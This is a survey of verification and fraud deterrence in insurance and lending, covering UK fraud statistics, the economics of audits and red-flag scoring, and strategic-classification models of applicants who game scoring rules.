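# Checking what applicants tell AI systems that price, lend and settle claims: the evidence from insurance fraud practice

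## What is checked, and the methods insurers use

Insurers and lenders base their decisions partly on facts that applicants supply, such as how far they drive in a year, what their job pays, or how badly a crash damaged their car. The applicant usually knows these facts better than the company does, and often gains by distorting them. Verification means testing such a statement against something other than the applicant's word, such as a bank record or an investigator's visit. Insurance companies developed many of the methods in use over decades of dealing with doubtful claims. Software, some of it AI, now applies those methods and acts on the results. The evidence on each method concerns how far it reduces false statements and how much it burdens people who told the truth.

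### A motor claim, a quote and a loan

Suppose a driver reports through her insurer's app that another car ran into the back of hers at a traffic light on Tuesday evening. She gives the place, the time and the other car's number plate. She says the collision crushed her bumper and bent the boot lid, uploads four photographs and attaches a garage's estimate for £1,900.

An automated claims system can check much of this in seconds. It can confirm from her policy that her cover was in force and that she was allowed to drive. Shared industry registers show her earlier claims, and the other driver's insurer may already have a report of the same collision. The system can also compare the estimate with the usual price of those parts on that model. But no record shows the state of the boot lid on Tuesday morning, so all these checks would still pass if the dent dated from a car park last winter.

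The claim then takes one of three routes. If it is small and agrees with the records, the system pays it. If something is missing, such as a photograph showing the number plate, the system requests it. If several features look unusual together, such as a policy bought nine days earlier and a second claim within the year, the system refers the claim to a person, often in a special investigation unit, the insurer's team that audits suspicious claims. An audit is a costly investigation of one claim or application, in which an engineer inspects the car or an investigator talks to the driver and the witnesses.

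Insurers check quotes differently from claims, because the sums are smaller and no loss has occurred yet. The applicant states her age, address, past claims, annual mileage and who drives the car most. The insurer can match her age, address and claims history to records before it shows a price. Mileage and main driver are much harder to match, and a few pounds of extra premium would not cover the cost of an investigation. An insurer may therefore accept those answers and check them only if she makes a claim, so a customer who filled in the form wrongly may not find out until she needs a payout.

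Income is usually the most important statement in a loan application. Upstart, an American company that runs an AI lending platform for banks, verifies the information in an application before estimating the risk. In April 2026 it added fuller bank-account data to its income check for home equity credit lines, according to Upstart's *UPST Q1 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Bank data can show whether a salary arrives each month, but not whether the borrower will spend the loan as stated.

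The clearest figure for how often software now decides alone comes from lending. In May 2026, Upstart (2026) reported that more than 90% of its loans go through with no human intervention on its side. The figure is part of the company's standard description of itself (a November 2025 release has the same wording), and it counts only loans made, so it leaves out applicants who gave up partway. For home loans, the share was only a little over a quarter in early 2026.

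The evidence for insurance is less direct. The European insurance supervisor, EIOPA, surveyed 347 insurers in 25 countries. Its *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) reports that nearly two-thirds already use generative AI, mostly at the proof-of-concept stage. According to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance*, only 84 of the 957 uses that insurers listed involved agents, meaning software that carries out a series of steps by itself. These are counts of firms and projects, not of claims settled without a person, and they leave out the older statistical models that insurers use to score claims.

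British figures are broader but older. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) found that 75% of financial firms used AI and that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, according to techUK's *New findings from BoE and FCA survey on AI adoption* (2024). The regulators are now running a new survey, according to the *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan*.

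### Mistakes, misrepresentation, padding and invention

A system that treats every wrong statement as fraud will accuse many people who meant no harm. An honest error is a wrong answer given with no aim of gaining by it, as when a driver guesses 6,000 miles and covers 9,000. Misrepresentation is a false or missing statement in an application for cover or credit. UK insurers count it as fraud when the applicant does it deliberately to get cover or a lower premium, but the form doesn't show whether a wrong mileage was deliberate. Gaming is the general term for changing what one reports, without changing the facts, to get a better decision.

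Claims fraud divides into padding, which exaggerates a real loss, and losses that the claimant invents or stages. Padding seems to be far more common. Müller, Schmeiser and Wagner's *Insurance Claims Fraud* describes outright fraud as a minority of illegitimate claims, with most of the rest inflating a real loss. Cases detected in the UK in 2025 included 26,900 exaggerated losses and about 5,600 contrived ones, according to Actuarial Post's *Insurers detect £1.34 billion of bogus claims*. The insurer Aviva has also seen motor fraud shift from staged collisions towards inflated costs for repair, replacement cars and injury, according to Insurance Times' *‘We work tirelessly to root out fraud and stop it’*.

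Padding is also the hardest kind of fraud to detect. In a padded motor claim, the collision happened, the other driver confirms it, and the photographs are genuine. Only the amount is wrong, and a repair cost is partly a matter of opinion. An audit often costs more than it saves. If an engineer's visit costs £200 and the padding comes to £150, the insurer loses £50 even if it finds the padding. Intent is also hard to establish, and Worsfold (2026), in *The changing face of insurance fraudsters*, describes insurers struggling to tell deliberate deception from opportunism and financial hardship.

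*Is Investment in Prevention Correlated with Insurance Fraud?* (Feess, Nguyen and Noy, 2025) reports an online experiment with 956 participants. Those who played policyholders and suffered a loss could report the true figure or a higher one, knowing that nobody would punish a false report. About 47% inflated the loss. Real claimants face larger sums and may resent their insurer, so this is not an estimate of how many people inflate motor insurance claims. It does suggest that many people would inflate a claim if nothing stopped them, and that about half may need no checking.

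### Catching people and putting them off

Detection means finding a false statement after someone has made it. Deterrence means that the expectation of being caught or penalized keeps people from making false statements. One can occur without the other, as a made-up example shows.

Suppose 10,000 people make claims, and 1,000 of them would each pad their claim by £500 if nobody checked. Insurer A announces that it will audit one claim in twenty, chosen at random, and refuse the whole of any claim it finds padded. If this deters 800 of the 1,000, 200 padded claims remain, and A's 500 audits catch about 10 of them. A's hit rate, the share of audited claims that turn out false, is 2%, and it has caught £5,000 of padding. Insurer B, with the same customers, announces nothing and uses a scoring model that catches 300 of the 1,000 padded claims. B can report £150,000 of detected fraud, thirty times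 as much as A, but it still pays out £350,000 in padding, compared with A's £95,000.

The result of that example depends entirely on the figure of 800, which is an assumption. For a customer who weighs only money, padding brings in £500 nineteen times out of twenty, so getting caught would have to cost more than £9,500 to make honesty the better choice. Losing a £1,900 claim costs far less than that. The 800 would have to stop for some other reason, perhaps because they overestimate the risk, fear a fraud record, or dislike lying once someone has reminded them that it is lying. Whether real people respond this way has to be tested, and counting caught fraudsters cannot show it.

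Insurer A's scheme also burdens honest customers. It audited about 490 of the 9,800 people who claimed truthfully, a false referral rate (the share of honest claims sent for audit) of 5%. The time, paperwork and delay that checking imposes are called friction, a term that also covers valid claims abandoned because the process wears people out. Friction may even encourage fraud. Müller and colleagues cite earlier work by Viaene and Dedene, who found that policyholders were more likely to commit fraud after an insurer had paid them late or too little.

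Another harm is unfair burden, which arises when checks or false accusations fall more heavily on some groups of honest people than on others. B's overall false referral rate may be low even if its model flags honest claimants in one district three times as often as elsewhere. Choosing whom to check by lottery avoids this disparity in selection, but an audit that demands receipts is still harder on people who pay in cash.

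### What the industry totals measure

UK insurers detected £1.34 billion of fraudulent claims in 2025, according to the Association of British Insurers (ABI), their trade body. The total rose 14% from the year before, while the number of cases fell 2.7% to 93,900 (Hughes, *Insurance fraud hits £1.34bn as criminals target bigger payouts*, 6 October 2026). Motor insurance made up 55% of the cases. Insurers also stopped fraudulent applications that the ABI valued at £1.8 billion, and the number stopped rose 24%.

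Totals for detected fraud leave out the fraud that insurers miss, which may be the larger part. According to Pinsent Masons' *Insurers count the cost of insurance fraud*, the ABI reported £730 million of detected fraud for 2008 and estimated that another £1.9 billion went undetected. If that estimate is right, insurers found a little over a quarter of fraud by value. These figures are old, and the second is an estimate of fraud that nobody observed.

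The total detected also depends on how hard insurers look. Insurance Times' *Claims director says insurer is ‘committed to tackling fraud’* reports that the specialist insurer Ecclesiastical raised its fraud detection rate from 8.3% to 13.8% in a year and credited training and staff development. The rise is not evidence that its customers became less honest. Similarly, the national figures for 2025 show fewer cases but a higher value, which the ABI's head of fraud attributes to fraudsters seeking bigger payouts. Insurers would produce the same pattern if they moved their investigators to bigger claims.

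Some of the "detected" fraud may not be fraud. Feess and colleagues point out that only a small part of these cases is likely to reach a court, so the label mostly rests on the insurer's own judgment. Aviva (2026) counts 18,400 "suspect" claims for 2025 under a headline about stopping fraud. It also stopped more than 105,000 applications, a growing share of them involving ghost broking, in which a sham broker sells worthless cover or cover obtained with false details. The person named on such an application may be the broker's victim.

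The ABI's fraud figures for past years can change. Its *Industry Detects £1 bn in fraudulent claims amid crackdown on insurance fraud* gave 84,400 cases for 2023, and a year later its *Fraudulent insurance claims continue to top £1 billion* gave 88,100 for the same year. This revision of about 4.4% is small, but larger than the 2.7% fall in cases in 2025.

### The methods

Matching third-party data means comparing an applicant's statement with facts from another source, such as an employer, a bank or a claims register. Upstart, for example, uses bank-account data to check stated income. Honest applicants rarely notice the check unless the record about them is wrong.

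Red-flag scoring with referral uses features that are more common among false claims than among true ones. A model combines many of these features into a score and sends the highest-scoring claims to investigators. Feess and colleagues list the usual features as demographics, contract terms, the details of the accident and the claim, and the policyholder's history. Using demographics is an obvious way for scoring to burden some groups unfairly.

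Insurers pick claims for random audits by lottery. Müller and colleagues model this choice with two numbers, the chance of an audit and its cost, and assume that an audit always exposes a false claim. A lottery is a wasteful way to catch people, but it shows how common false claims are among claims that nobody suspected, which a scoring system cannot do.

A warning on a form reminds the claimant of the penalty for fraud, and an honesty statement is a declaration of truth that the claimant signs. Neither detects fraud, so they can only help by deterring it. Both cost almost nothing, and insurers can test them on large numbers of customers.

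Insurers check the documents and photos that come with a claim, for example to see whether the shop issued a receipt or whether the same picture appeared in an earlier claim. Aviva reports that fraudsters increasingly submit images and documents made with AI, which makes these checks less reliable.

In an interview, a claims handler or software questions the claimant and looks for answers that conflict with each other or with the file. Interviews can reveal facts that no record holds, such as the age of a dent. But they take up the time of everyone interviewed, and an honest person who is nervous may do badly.

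Penalties for fraud range from refusing the inflated part of a claim to cancelling the policy, listing the person on a register and prosecuting. Müller and colleagues explain that in Germany an insurer can charge the policyholder for the investigation and will often refuse to cover that person again. Aviva counted 37 years of custodial and suspended sentences in 2025 for the worst cases. Few cases get that far, so penalties must deter fraud mostly through what other customers believe would happen to them.

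Insurers can also write contracts that leave less to misreport. They can send the car to their own repairer instead of paying cash against an estimate, pay a fixed sum per event, or record mileage with a device in the car. Some insurers raise the next premium after any claim, which makes inventing a loss less attractive but also charges honest claimants more. Some contract terms can increase misreporting. Feess and colleagues cite an experiment by Fiederling and von Bieberstein in which people misreported more often when they had a larger deductible, though tying premiums to claims history reduced the effect.

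## Theory of insurance audits: how many claims to check, and which

The invented example of insurers A and B left open how many people stop lying when an insurer starts to audit. Economists have studied this question since the 1970s, using models in which the claimant knows what happened and the insurer can find out only by paying for an investigation. Picard (2025), in *Economic Analysis of Insurance Fraud*, calls this approach costly state verification. The models use assumptions about what claimants want and know to derive an audit rate and a rule for choosing which claims to audit.

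### The audit rate that makes lying unprofitable

Consider a driver who has had no accident, has no scruples about lying and cares only about her average gain in money. If she files a false claim and the insurer pays it without an audit, she gains the value of the claim, t. If an audit exposes her, she gets nothing and pays a fine, B. When the chance of an audit is q, her average gain from lying is (1 − q)t − qB. This is zero or less, and so she is deterred, when q is at least t/(t + B).

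With no fine, B is 0 and the formula gives 1, so the insurer has to audit every claim. Someone who loses nothing when caught will lie if there is any chance of getting away with it. With a fine of three times the claim, B is 3t and the formula gives 1/4, so auditing one claim in four is enough. The £9,500 penalty in the example of insurer A comes from the same formula.

The same logic applies to tax enforcement. *Optimal hybrid tax enforcement* (2026) derives that, to deter firms from understating their profits, the chance of an audit must be at least one divided by the penalty multiple. That multiple includes repayment of the tax itself, so a fine of three times the unpaid tax gives a multiple of four and requires an audit rate of at least one in four.

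B covers anything the claimant loses by being exposed, including money the insurer owed her. Suppose a repair costs £1,750 and she claims £1,900. If the insurer refuses only the extra £150, B is 0 and she gains on average by padding at any audit rate below 100%. If it refuses the whole claim, she also loses the £1,750, and the audit rate that deters her falls to 150/1,900, or about 8%. Müller and colleagues use the second rule in their main example.

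Since B is in the denominator, an insurer can audit less if the penalty is heavier. *Combatting Fraud in Artificial Currency Based Government Benefits Programs* (2024) simulates a benefits scheme in which each audit costs $50. Raising the fine from $100 to $300, and then to $500, lowered the total cost each time because fewer people misreported. The law and people's limited wealth rule out the extreme version of this approach, with enormous fines and almost no audits. So does the chance of fining an honest person, which the simple model leaves out.

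### Why checking everything wastes money

*Optimal Auditing with Scoring* (Dionne, Giuliano and Picard, 2009) uses figures from a large European motor insurer that handled about 500,000 claims over the period studied. An audit cost €280 on average, so auditing every claim would have cost €140 million. The false claims totalled about €51 million.

Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, gave the general reason for an insurer to leave some claims unchecked. He began with a simple scheme, much like a policy with a deductible, in which customers bear small losses themselves and the insurer verifies every claim. He then worked through an example with only two possible outcomes, one good and one bad. If the insurer verifies every report of the bad outcome, a liar ends up far worse off than an honest person. The insurer can therefore save money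 by lowering the chance of verification until lying leaves a customer as well off as honesty does. Dionne and colleagues credit Mookherjee and Png (1989) with showing that random audits do better than schemes that settle in advance which reports to check.

In some of these models, the insurer should also reward honest people for the trouble of an audit. *Fraudulent Claims and Nitpicky Insurers* (Bourgeon and Picard, 2012) shows that an insurer able to keep its promises should pay a bonus to anyone whose claim survives an audit and slightly less to everyone else. Liars collect only the smaller payment, so they gain less from lying and the insurer needs fewer audits. *Optimal Insurance Under Random Auditing* (Fagart and Picard, 1999) reaches a similar contract, with an extra deductible on unverified claims. However, an insurer that owes a bonus after each audit saves money by quietly auditing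 less.

A lottery would save the European insurer money only by deterring false claims. About 8% of its claims were false and the average claim was €1,284, so auditing a randomly chosen claim would recover about €103 on average and cost €280. If the lottery deterred nobody, the insurer would lose an average of about €177 per audit.

### Claimants with scruples

The formula t/(t + B) implies that everyone lies when the audit rate is just below that value and nobody lies when it is above. The experiment by Feess and colleagues suggested that real people differ more than that. Dionne and colleagues account for this in their model with a moral cost, meaning how much a person minds lying. It varies from person to person, and the insurer cannot observe it.

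If we measure the moral cost of lying in money, a person lies only when the average gain, (1 − q)t − qB, is larger than that cost. For example, suppose a driver with a genuine £1,400 loss could add £500, and the insurer refuses the whole claim if an audit finds padding. With no audits, every such driver whose moral cost is below £500 pads. When the insurer audits one claim in twenty, the average gain falls to 0.95 × £500 minus 0.05 × £1,400, or £405, so the audits deter only drivers whose moral cost is between £405 and £500. If many drivers are in that band, a low audit rate prevents a lot of padding. If most padders hardly mind lying, audits prevent very little until the audit rate approaches 26%, where the average gain falls to zero. An insurer cannot work out from theory alone which of these cases describes its customers.

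Scruples also change how much fraud the insurer should aim to prevent. Each further audit deters some people and costs €280, but at some point the audit costs more than the fraud it prevents. An insurer that wants to minimize its costs may therefore tolerate some fraud, as Müller and colleagues also conclude.

### Ranking claims by their red flags

Choosing claims to audit at random ignores everything the insurer already knows about them. Dionne and colleagues combined the theory of audits with the red-flag scores that insurers use in practice.

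The insurer had 13 useful yes-or-no flags, including a late report, a falsified or duplicated bill, reluctance to hand over original documents, pressure for a quick settlement and cover bought shortly before the loss. These flags can combine in 8,192 patterns. The likelihood ratio for each pattern is its estimated frequency among false claims divided by its estimated frequency among honest ones. About 24% of honest claims had no flags, compared with under 2% of false ones, so the ratio for that pattern is about 0.08.

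The odds that a claim with a given pattern is false equal the odds before anyone looked at the pattern, multiplied by the pattern's ratio. If 8% of claims are false, the starting odds are 8 to 92. A pattern with a ratio of 3.2 raises them to about 26 to 92, a probability of roughly 22%.

The insurer then ranks the patterns by ratio, picks a cutoff, sends every claim above it to the special investigation unit and pays every claim below it. No other rule catches more false claims for the same number of honest ones investigated, because the insurer always picks the patterns that best separate the two groups. Lowering the cutoff catches more false claims but also sends more honest ones for audit. With the European figures, fraud and audits together cost €61.60 a year per policyholder if the insurer audits every claim, €22.60 if it audits none and €13.21 at the best cutoff.

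This rule fits the theory of random audits, even though it always treats the same pattern the same way, because a claimant doesn't know which pattern his claim will show. Someone inventing a theft cannot be sure whether the assessor will become suspicious or whether the story will look unclear on paper. At the best cutoff, a false claim has a 67% chance of showing a pattern that leads to an audit, which deters him as much as a random audit with the same probability would. An honest claim has a 4% chance. Random audits that caught 67% of false claims would also have to check 67% of honest ones, and would cost about €93 million instead of €13 million.

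### What the rule would save, and how far to trust the figure

At this cutoff the insurer audits 9.23% of its files, or about 46,000 claims, and 57.8% of the audited claims turn out to be false. The insurer saves €21 million of the €51 million it would otherwise pay out on false claims. It also investigates about 19,500 people who told the truth and pays about 13,300 undetected false claims.

These figures depend on how the researchers decided which claims were false. Claims handlers had sent 857 files to the investigation unit, which cleared 184 and classed the other 673 as established or suspected fraud. The researchers counted all 673 as fraud, though some of those claimants may have been honest. If so, the flags partly predict investigators' suspicions rather than fraud. One of the flags was itself an expert's fraud alert. The comparison group was drawn from 1,000 files that nobody had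 suspected, but the researchers left out 55 that contained some sign of fraud. Leaving out such doubtful files makes false and honest claims look easier to tell apart than they are.

The researchers also treated 8% as the fraud rate with no auditing, although the insurer's investigation unit was already at work. Part of the €21 million may therefore be money the insurer was already saving. Only tests on other past claims can show how well such scores do on files that weren't used to build them.

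Another assumption, by contrast, may make the estimated saving too low. The researchers had no data on how claimants respond to audits, so their main calculation assumes no deterrence and counts only the saving from refusing claims. Yet a two-in-three chance of an audit ought to deter many people. According to the formula, a penalty of about €640 would be enough to stop an unscrupulous claimant who knew the odds.

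The model can also set different cutoffs for different customers. Drivers with only third-party cover had an estimated fraud rate of 10.0%, compared with 5.8% for drivers who had damage cover and a car in keeping with their income. The best audit strategy would check about 16% of claims from the first group and 6% from the second. The paper also gives a hit rate of 69.5% for the first group, which cannot be right, because audits would then find fraud in 11% of the group's claims when only 10% are fraudulent. Whatever the exact figures, honest drivers with only third-party cover would be investigated more often because other drivers with the same cover commit more fraud. An insurer could justify that on cost, but it is an unfair burden in the sense used earlier.

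### Keeping to the policy when an audit loses money

An audit pays for itself when the expected recovery, which is the chance of fraud times €1,284, exceeds the audit's €280 cost. This happens when the chance of fraud is above about 22% (280/1,284). The best cutoff in the main calculation is almost exactly this break-even chance, because the calculation assumes no deterrence and the only reason to audit is then the money recovered.

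Dionne and colleagues show that when audits deter fraud, the best cutoff for auditing can be below the break-even point. For example, auditing a claim whose pattern indicates a 15% chance of fraud recovers €193 on average and costs €280, a loss of €87. But under their policy, a false claim costs the insurer about €614 on average, counting both audits and payments on undetected false claims. Seven audits that lose €87 each cost the insurer €609 in total, so it comes out slightly ahead if they deter one false claim.

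This benefit comes before the audit, because by the time a claim arrives, the claimant has already decided whether to lie. Auditing the claim can then only lose the insurer €87. An insurer that judges each claim on its own will skip the audit, and once claimants learn this, they have less reason to be honest. The policy works only if the insurer commits to it in advance and then carries out audits that it would rather skip.

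Bourgeon and Picard model an insurer that cannot commit to auditing, assuming that customers have no scruples and claims show no red flags. If there are few false claims, audits lose money and the insurer stops auditing. People then start to lie, false claims become common and audits become profitable again. The process settles when the share of false claims equals the cost of an audit divided by the value of a claim, because the insurer is then indifferent between auditing and paying. With the European figures, that share is 22%, compared with zero for an insurer that can commit. Both insurers audit the same proportion of claims. For every €100 of genuine losses, customers would pay about €128 in premiums at the insurer that cannot commit and about €105 at the one that can, assuming a fine of three times the claim. The real insurer's 8% is far below 22%, perhaps because many of its customers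 have scruples.

Bourgeon and Picard also use this problem to explain a common complaint, that insurers look for excuses to cut honest claims. If an audit lets the insurer reduce the payment on a technicality, it has a reason to audit even when it expects little fraud. In their model, an insurer that could deduct the full €280 cost of an audit from the payment on each honest claim it audited would audit willingly, and fraud would disappear. Customers would be better off overall, although those audited would bear the cost. The result holds even if such treatment makes people feel less guilty about lying to their insurer, as long as this affects only how often the insurer has to audit.

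Outsiders cannot easily tell whether an insurer is keeping a promise to audit, because when audits are random it is extremely hard to check whether the auditor is following the announced policy (Pollrich 2017, *Mediated audits*). Delegation is one remedy. Melumad and Mookherjee (1989), in *Delegation as Commitment*, show that a government can do as well as if it had committed perfectly by handing its tax audits to a manager and paying that manager according to published totals. An insurer could partly commit itself by fixing its referral rule in software and letting an outside auditor read the log, though its managers could still move the cutoff or cut the audit budget.

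### Paying investigators

For the same reason, Dionne and colleagues conclude that an insurer should not run its investigation unit as a profit centre. A unit judged on its profits will drop every claim below the 22% threshold, including those worth auditing to deter fraud.

A flat bonus for each liar caught causes a similar problem. Investigators will concentrate on the types of customer they catch lying most often and neglect the rest, even where auditing the rest would deter more people. The researchers recommend a larger bonus where success is less likely. Suppose investigators find fraud in 60% of audits of one group and 30% of audits of another. A bonus of €50 in the first group and €100 in the second earns them an average of €30 per audit in both, so they have no reason to prefer one group.

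*Decentralized Deterrence, with an Application to Labor Tax Auditing* (Di Porto, Persico and Sahuguet, 2012) considers a standard model in which the best tax audit policy catches no one. The agency audits reports below a cutoff often enough that nobody dares to file a false one, and never audits the rest. Every cheat therefore reports exactly the cutoff figure and escapes audit. If the agency pays auditors for the evasion they uncover, they will audit reports at or above the cutoff instead, because that is where the cheats are. If it pays them nothing extra, they have no reason to work.

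The same researchers then estimated how much this matters in practice, using audits of Italian firms' labour taxes. The auditors' behaviour was consistent with trying to catch as many cheats as possible. In the researchers' simulation, switching to the deterrence policy would have raised only about 5% more revenue, partly because the agency was already collecting more than 80% of the most it could get. Nobody has shown that this result carries over to insurance claims, but it is a reason to doubt that commitment matters as much in practice as in the simple model, where fraud rises from zero to 22% without it.

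### Hidden flags and unknown audit rates

The analysis so far assumes that claimants can't control which flags they raise, but experienced fraudsters can avoid some by reporting promptly, telling a consistent story and waiting a few months after buying the policy. Dionne and colleagues extend their model to claimants who can sometimes switch a flag off, and the ranking-and-cutoff rule still holds as long as the flags remain somewhat informative.

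Suppose a flag appears in 30% of false claims and 10% of honest ones. As more fraudsters learn to avoid it, the insurer catches fewer liars for each honest person it investigates. If half of all fraudsters avoid it, it appears in 15% of false claims and is still useful. If two-thirds do, it appears in 10% of both false and honest claims and no longer helps tell them apart. The researchers treat the ability to hide a flag as fixed, and mention learning over time only as a subject for later work.

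The rule fails if claimants know the exact cutoff and can choose which side of it to be on. Müller and colleagues give the example of an insurer that audits only claims above a certain amount. This policy becomes very ineffective once customers, or the garages that write their estimates, learn the amount. A separate body of theory deals with the problems that arise when applicants can learn a scoring rule and respond to it.

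An insurer with too few investigators can set a cutoff and randomly audit claims above it. Brzustowski and Erlanson (2024), in *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity*, study someone who gives money to several applicants but can audit only a few. The best scheme randomly audits applicants who ask for more than a cutoff amount, and adjusts the payments so that applicants still do best by being honest.

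Claimants may also not know how often the insurer audits. In another extension, Dionne and colleagues assume that people start with a guess and revise it as they hear what happened to other people's false claims. More audits still mean less fraud, because more of the stories people hear involve an audit. The effect may be weak, though. Suppose a claimant gives his first guess as much weight as four stories, and he hears one. If the insurer raises its audit rate by ten percentage points, his estimate rises by only two points on average.

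This seems to favour publishing the audit rate, but Lang and Wambach (2013), in *The fog of fraud*, argue that an insurer may do better by not publishing it. Some people dislike not knowing the odds more than they dislike bad odds, so uncertainty deters them. Lang and Wambach point out that most insurers publish little about fraud detection, which fits this account, but insurers that detect little fraud would also have reason not to publish. For taxes, Scotchmer and Slemrod (1989), in *Randomness in tax enforcement*, find that in most cases people report more income when they are unsure how much an auditor would assess. Insurance claimants who are unsure how an engineer will price a dent might likewise claim more cautiously, including honest claimants, who would then receive less than they are owed.

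### When audits make mistakes

The main results above assume that an audit always reveals the truth. This is reasonable when police find a car in the garage of the owner who reported it stolen, but much less so when a repair bill has been padded.

If audits expose only six in ten of the false claims they check, the insurer must audit more to deter the same people. With a fine of three times the claim, the required audit rate rises from 25% to about 42%. With a fine of half the claim, it rises from 67% to 111%, so no amount of auditing will deter an unscrupulous claimant. A footnote in Bourgeon and Picard covers imperfect audits but prints the inequality for the fraud rate the wrong way round. Their formula shows that fraud rises when audits miss some of it. In their model without commitment, the share of false claims would rise from 22% to 36%. The European insurer's saving would shrink from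 €21 million to about €8 million if it kept the same cutoff and its audits missed four false claims in ten.

The opposite mistake, finding fraud in an honest claim, mostly harms honest claimants, whom the models leave out. If investigators wrongly accused 2% of the 19,500 honest people they audited, about 390 people would lose their payout and pay the penalty. Such errors also weaken deterrence, because they narrow the gap between a driver's risk of punishment if she pads a claim for a real loss and her risk if she doesn't.

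False accusations weaken the case for heavy fines and few audits. In *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever*, Ebrahimi and Franceschetti (2026) model a scoring rule combined with audits. They show that when audits sometimes accuse honest people, the best amount of auditing is the least that stops people gaming the rule. A company that does not bear the harm of false accusations will prefer heavier penalties and fewer audits than a planner who counts that harm.

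## Theory of scoring systems that applicants can game

The audit models described so far start with a claim the insurer has already received. But lenders and insurers also choose which questions to ask and how much each answer counts, and those choices affect what people lie about. Strategic classification is the study of scoring rules when the people being scored change the features they report in response to the rule. Until recently, most of this work left out audits.

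### A useful answer that is easy to fake

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti use the example of a lender that scores applicants on income, a credential and the assets they say they own. An applicant can raise her income by taking a second job, or she can inflate it on the form. She can earn the credential but cannot forge it. The asset figure is whatever she types. When applicants report it honestly, it helps predict who will repay. Once they learn that it affects their score, people with no savings can type the same figure as people with plenty, so it predicts much less.

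A lender whose only tool is the score can give the asset figure less weight or drop it. Estornell, Das and Vorobeychik (2020), in *Incentivizing Truthfulness Through Audits in Strategic Classification*, prove that when applicants lose nothing by lying and nobody checks, the only way to remove their reason to lie is for the score to ignore everything they report about themselves. An honest applicant with a modest income and large savings is then refused a loan that she would have repaid.

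Lying often costs something, such as the price of a doctored bank statement, and a lender can take that cost into account when it designs a scoring rule. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models this as a game between two players. One publishes a rule, and the other can pay to change his features before the first applies it. In the paper's example, a school learns that children from homes with many books do well, so it starts to count books when it admits pupils. Parents respond by filling the attic with books that nobody reads. Since parents buy books only when admission is worth more than the books cost, the school can work out in advance how many each parent will buy and choose a rule that still admits the right pupils.

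### Who pays when the lender raises the bar

The usual way to allow for gaming is to raise the cutoff. Suppose a lender wants customers with at least £10,000 in savings. An applicant can make her balance look larger for a week by borrowing, which costs her £2 for every £100 she adds, and getting the lender's loan is worth £200 to her. She will therefore add up to £9,900. If the cutoff is £10,000, someone with only £100 can reach it. If the cutoff is £19,900, someone who really has £10,000 will pay £198 to reach it, but someone with £9,900 won't, because it would cost £200, as much as the loan is worth.

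The lender now sorts its applicants perfectly. But every good customer with less than £19,900 has had to borrow money to look richer, and those with only just enough savings have lost almost all the benefit of the lender's loan.

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a scoring rule as the average cost that qualified people must incur to be accepted. They prove that any rule that is more accurate under gaming than the best rule that ignores gaming also imposes a larger social burden. They therefore recommend an acceptance threshold between the one that ignores gaming and the one that is best for the lender.

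The burden is also uneven. If two groups have the same savings but faking costs one of them twice as much, that group's burden is twice as large, and the gap widens each time the lender raises the cutoff. Milli and colleagues also studied 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers, so they would have to raise their scores more to meet a higher cutoff. The gap in burden grew with the cutoff at every cost of improving a score that the researchers tried. They assumed those costs instead of measuring them, so the data support the direction of the effect but not its size.

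Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2018), in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*, ask what happens when the lender must use the same bar for everyone. Suppose a second group of applicants pays £4 for every £100 borrowed, so its members can add only £4,900. A bar of £19,900 rejects those of them who have between £10,000 and £14,900, whom the lender wants. A bar of £14,900 lets them in, but it also admits people from the first group with as little as £5,000. Any bar in between leads to some of both mistakes. Hu and colleagues prove that, in general, the lender's best single rule wrongly admits some people who can game it cheaply and wrongly rejects some who can't.

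Hu and colleagues show that subsidizing the second group can benefit only the lender and leave both groups worse off. For example, suppose the lender starts with the bar at £14,900 and then pays half of that group's borrowing costs. Everyone can now add £9,900, so the lender moves the bar to £19,900 and sorts perfectly. No applicant gains. A member of the second group with £10,000 used to pay £196 and now pays £198, and one with £13,000 used to pay £76 and now pays £138.

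Raising the standard also works only if applicants can give a better answer than the one now required. An insurer that asks whether the car spends the night in a locked garage can't demand a better answer than yes. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti analyse a case in which the qualified applicants, who make up at most half of the total, are all at the top of the scale and the rest are at the bottom. If faking costs less than the loan is worth, a lender without checks can do no better than turn everyone away. With free and faultless checks, it can accept all the qualified applicants and nobody else. A lottery helps little without checks. If faking costs a fifth of what the loan is worth, a lottery that discourages it can accept honest applicants at most one time in five.

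### Adding checks to the score

Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also let the lender choose, for each feature that applicants can fake, the chance of detecting the fake. The lender sets a penalty for those it catches. The applicant then weighs the drawbacks of each option, including the honest one.

Suppose a loan is worth 1 to an applicant. Earning a credential that would get her the loan honestly costs 0.6, faking her income costs 0.3, and faking her assets costs 0.2. If the lender catches her faking, she loses the loan and suffers a penalty of 1, for a total loss of 2. When the lender detects 5% of fakes, the expected loss adds 0.1 to the cost of each fake, so faking income costs 0.4 and faking assets costs 0.3. Both cost less than the credential, and she fakes her assets because that costs least. When the lender detects 40%, the expected loss adds 0.8, the costs of faking rise to 1.1 and 1.0,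 and she earns the credential.

The lender can deter this applicant by detecting fewer than 40% of fakes. An applicant stops faking when the chance of detection times the loss from being caught exceeds what faking saves. This is the deterrence condition for insurance audits, with an honest alternative added. Faking assets saves her 0.4, so detecting 20% of asset fakes is enough. For income, detecting 15% is enough. The lender has to do both, because if it detects 20% of asset fakes but only 5% of income fakes, she will inflate her income instead.

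Another applicant might be unable to earn the credential. Faking her assets gains her 0.8 compared with going without the loan, so it takes a 40% detection rate to deter her. At that rate she gives up on the loan instead of improving. Deterrence succeeds in both cases, but only the first applicant becomes a better borrower.

Once checks remove the gain from faking, the lender can put the asset figure back into the score, and honest people with savings benefit from it again. The gain from checks can't exceed the value of the information in the fakeable features, so checking answers to a question that predicts little is not worthwhile.

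### Where to check, and how much faking to leave

A lender with a limited budget should spend its next pound checking the feature where that would deter the most people from faking, which may not be the feature they exaggerate most. If applicants caught faking lose 2, raising the detection rate on a feature from 10% to 11% deters the people who save between 0.20 and 0.22 by faking it. If 300 applicants are in that band for income and 50 for assets, the next pound should go on checking income, even if applicants exaggerate their assets more. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti prove that this rule gives the best overall plan when the gain from faking is spread smoothly and people don't switch from one fake to another.

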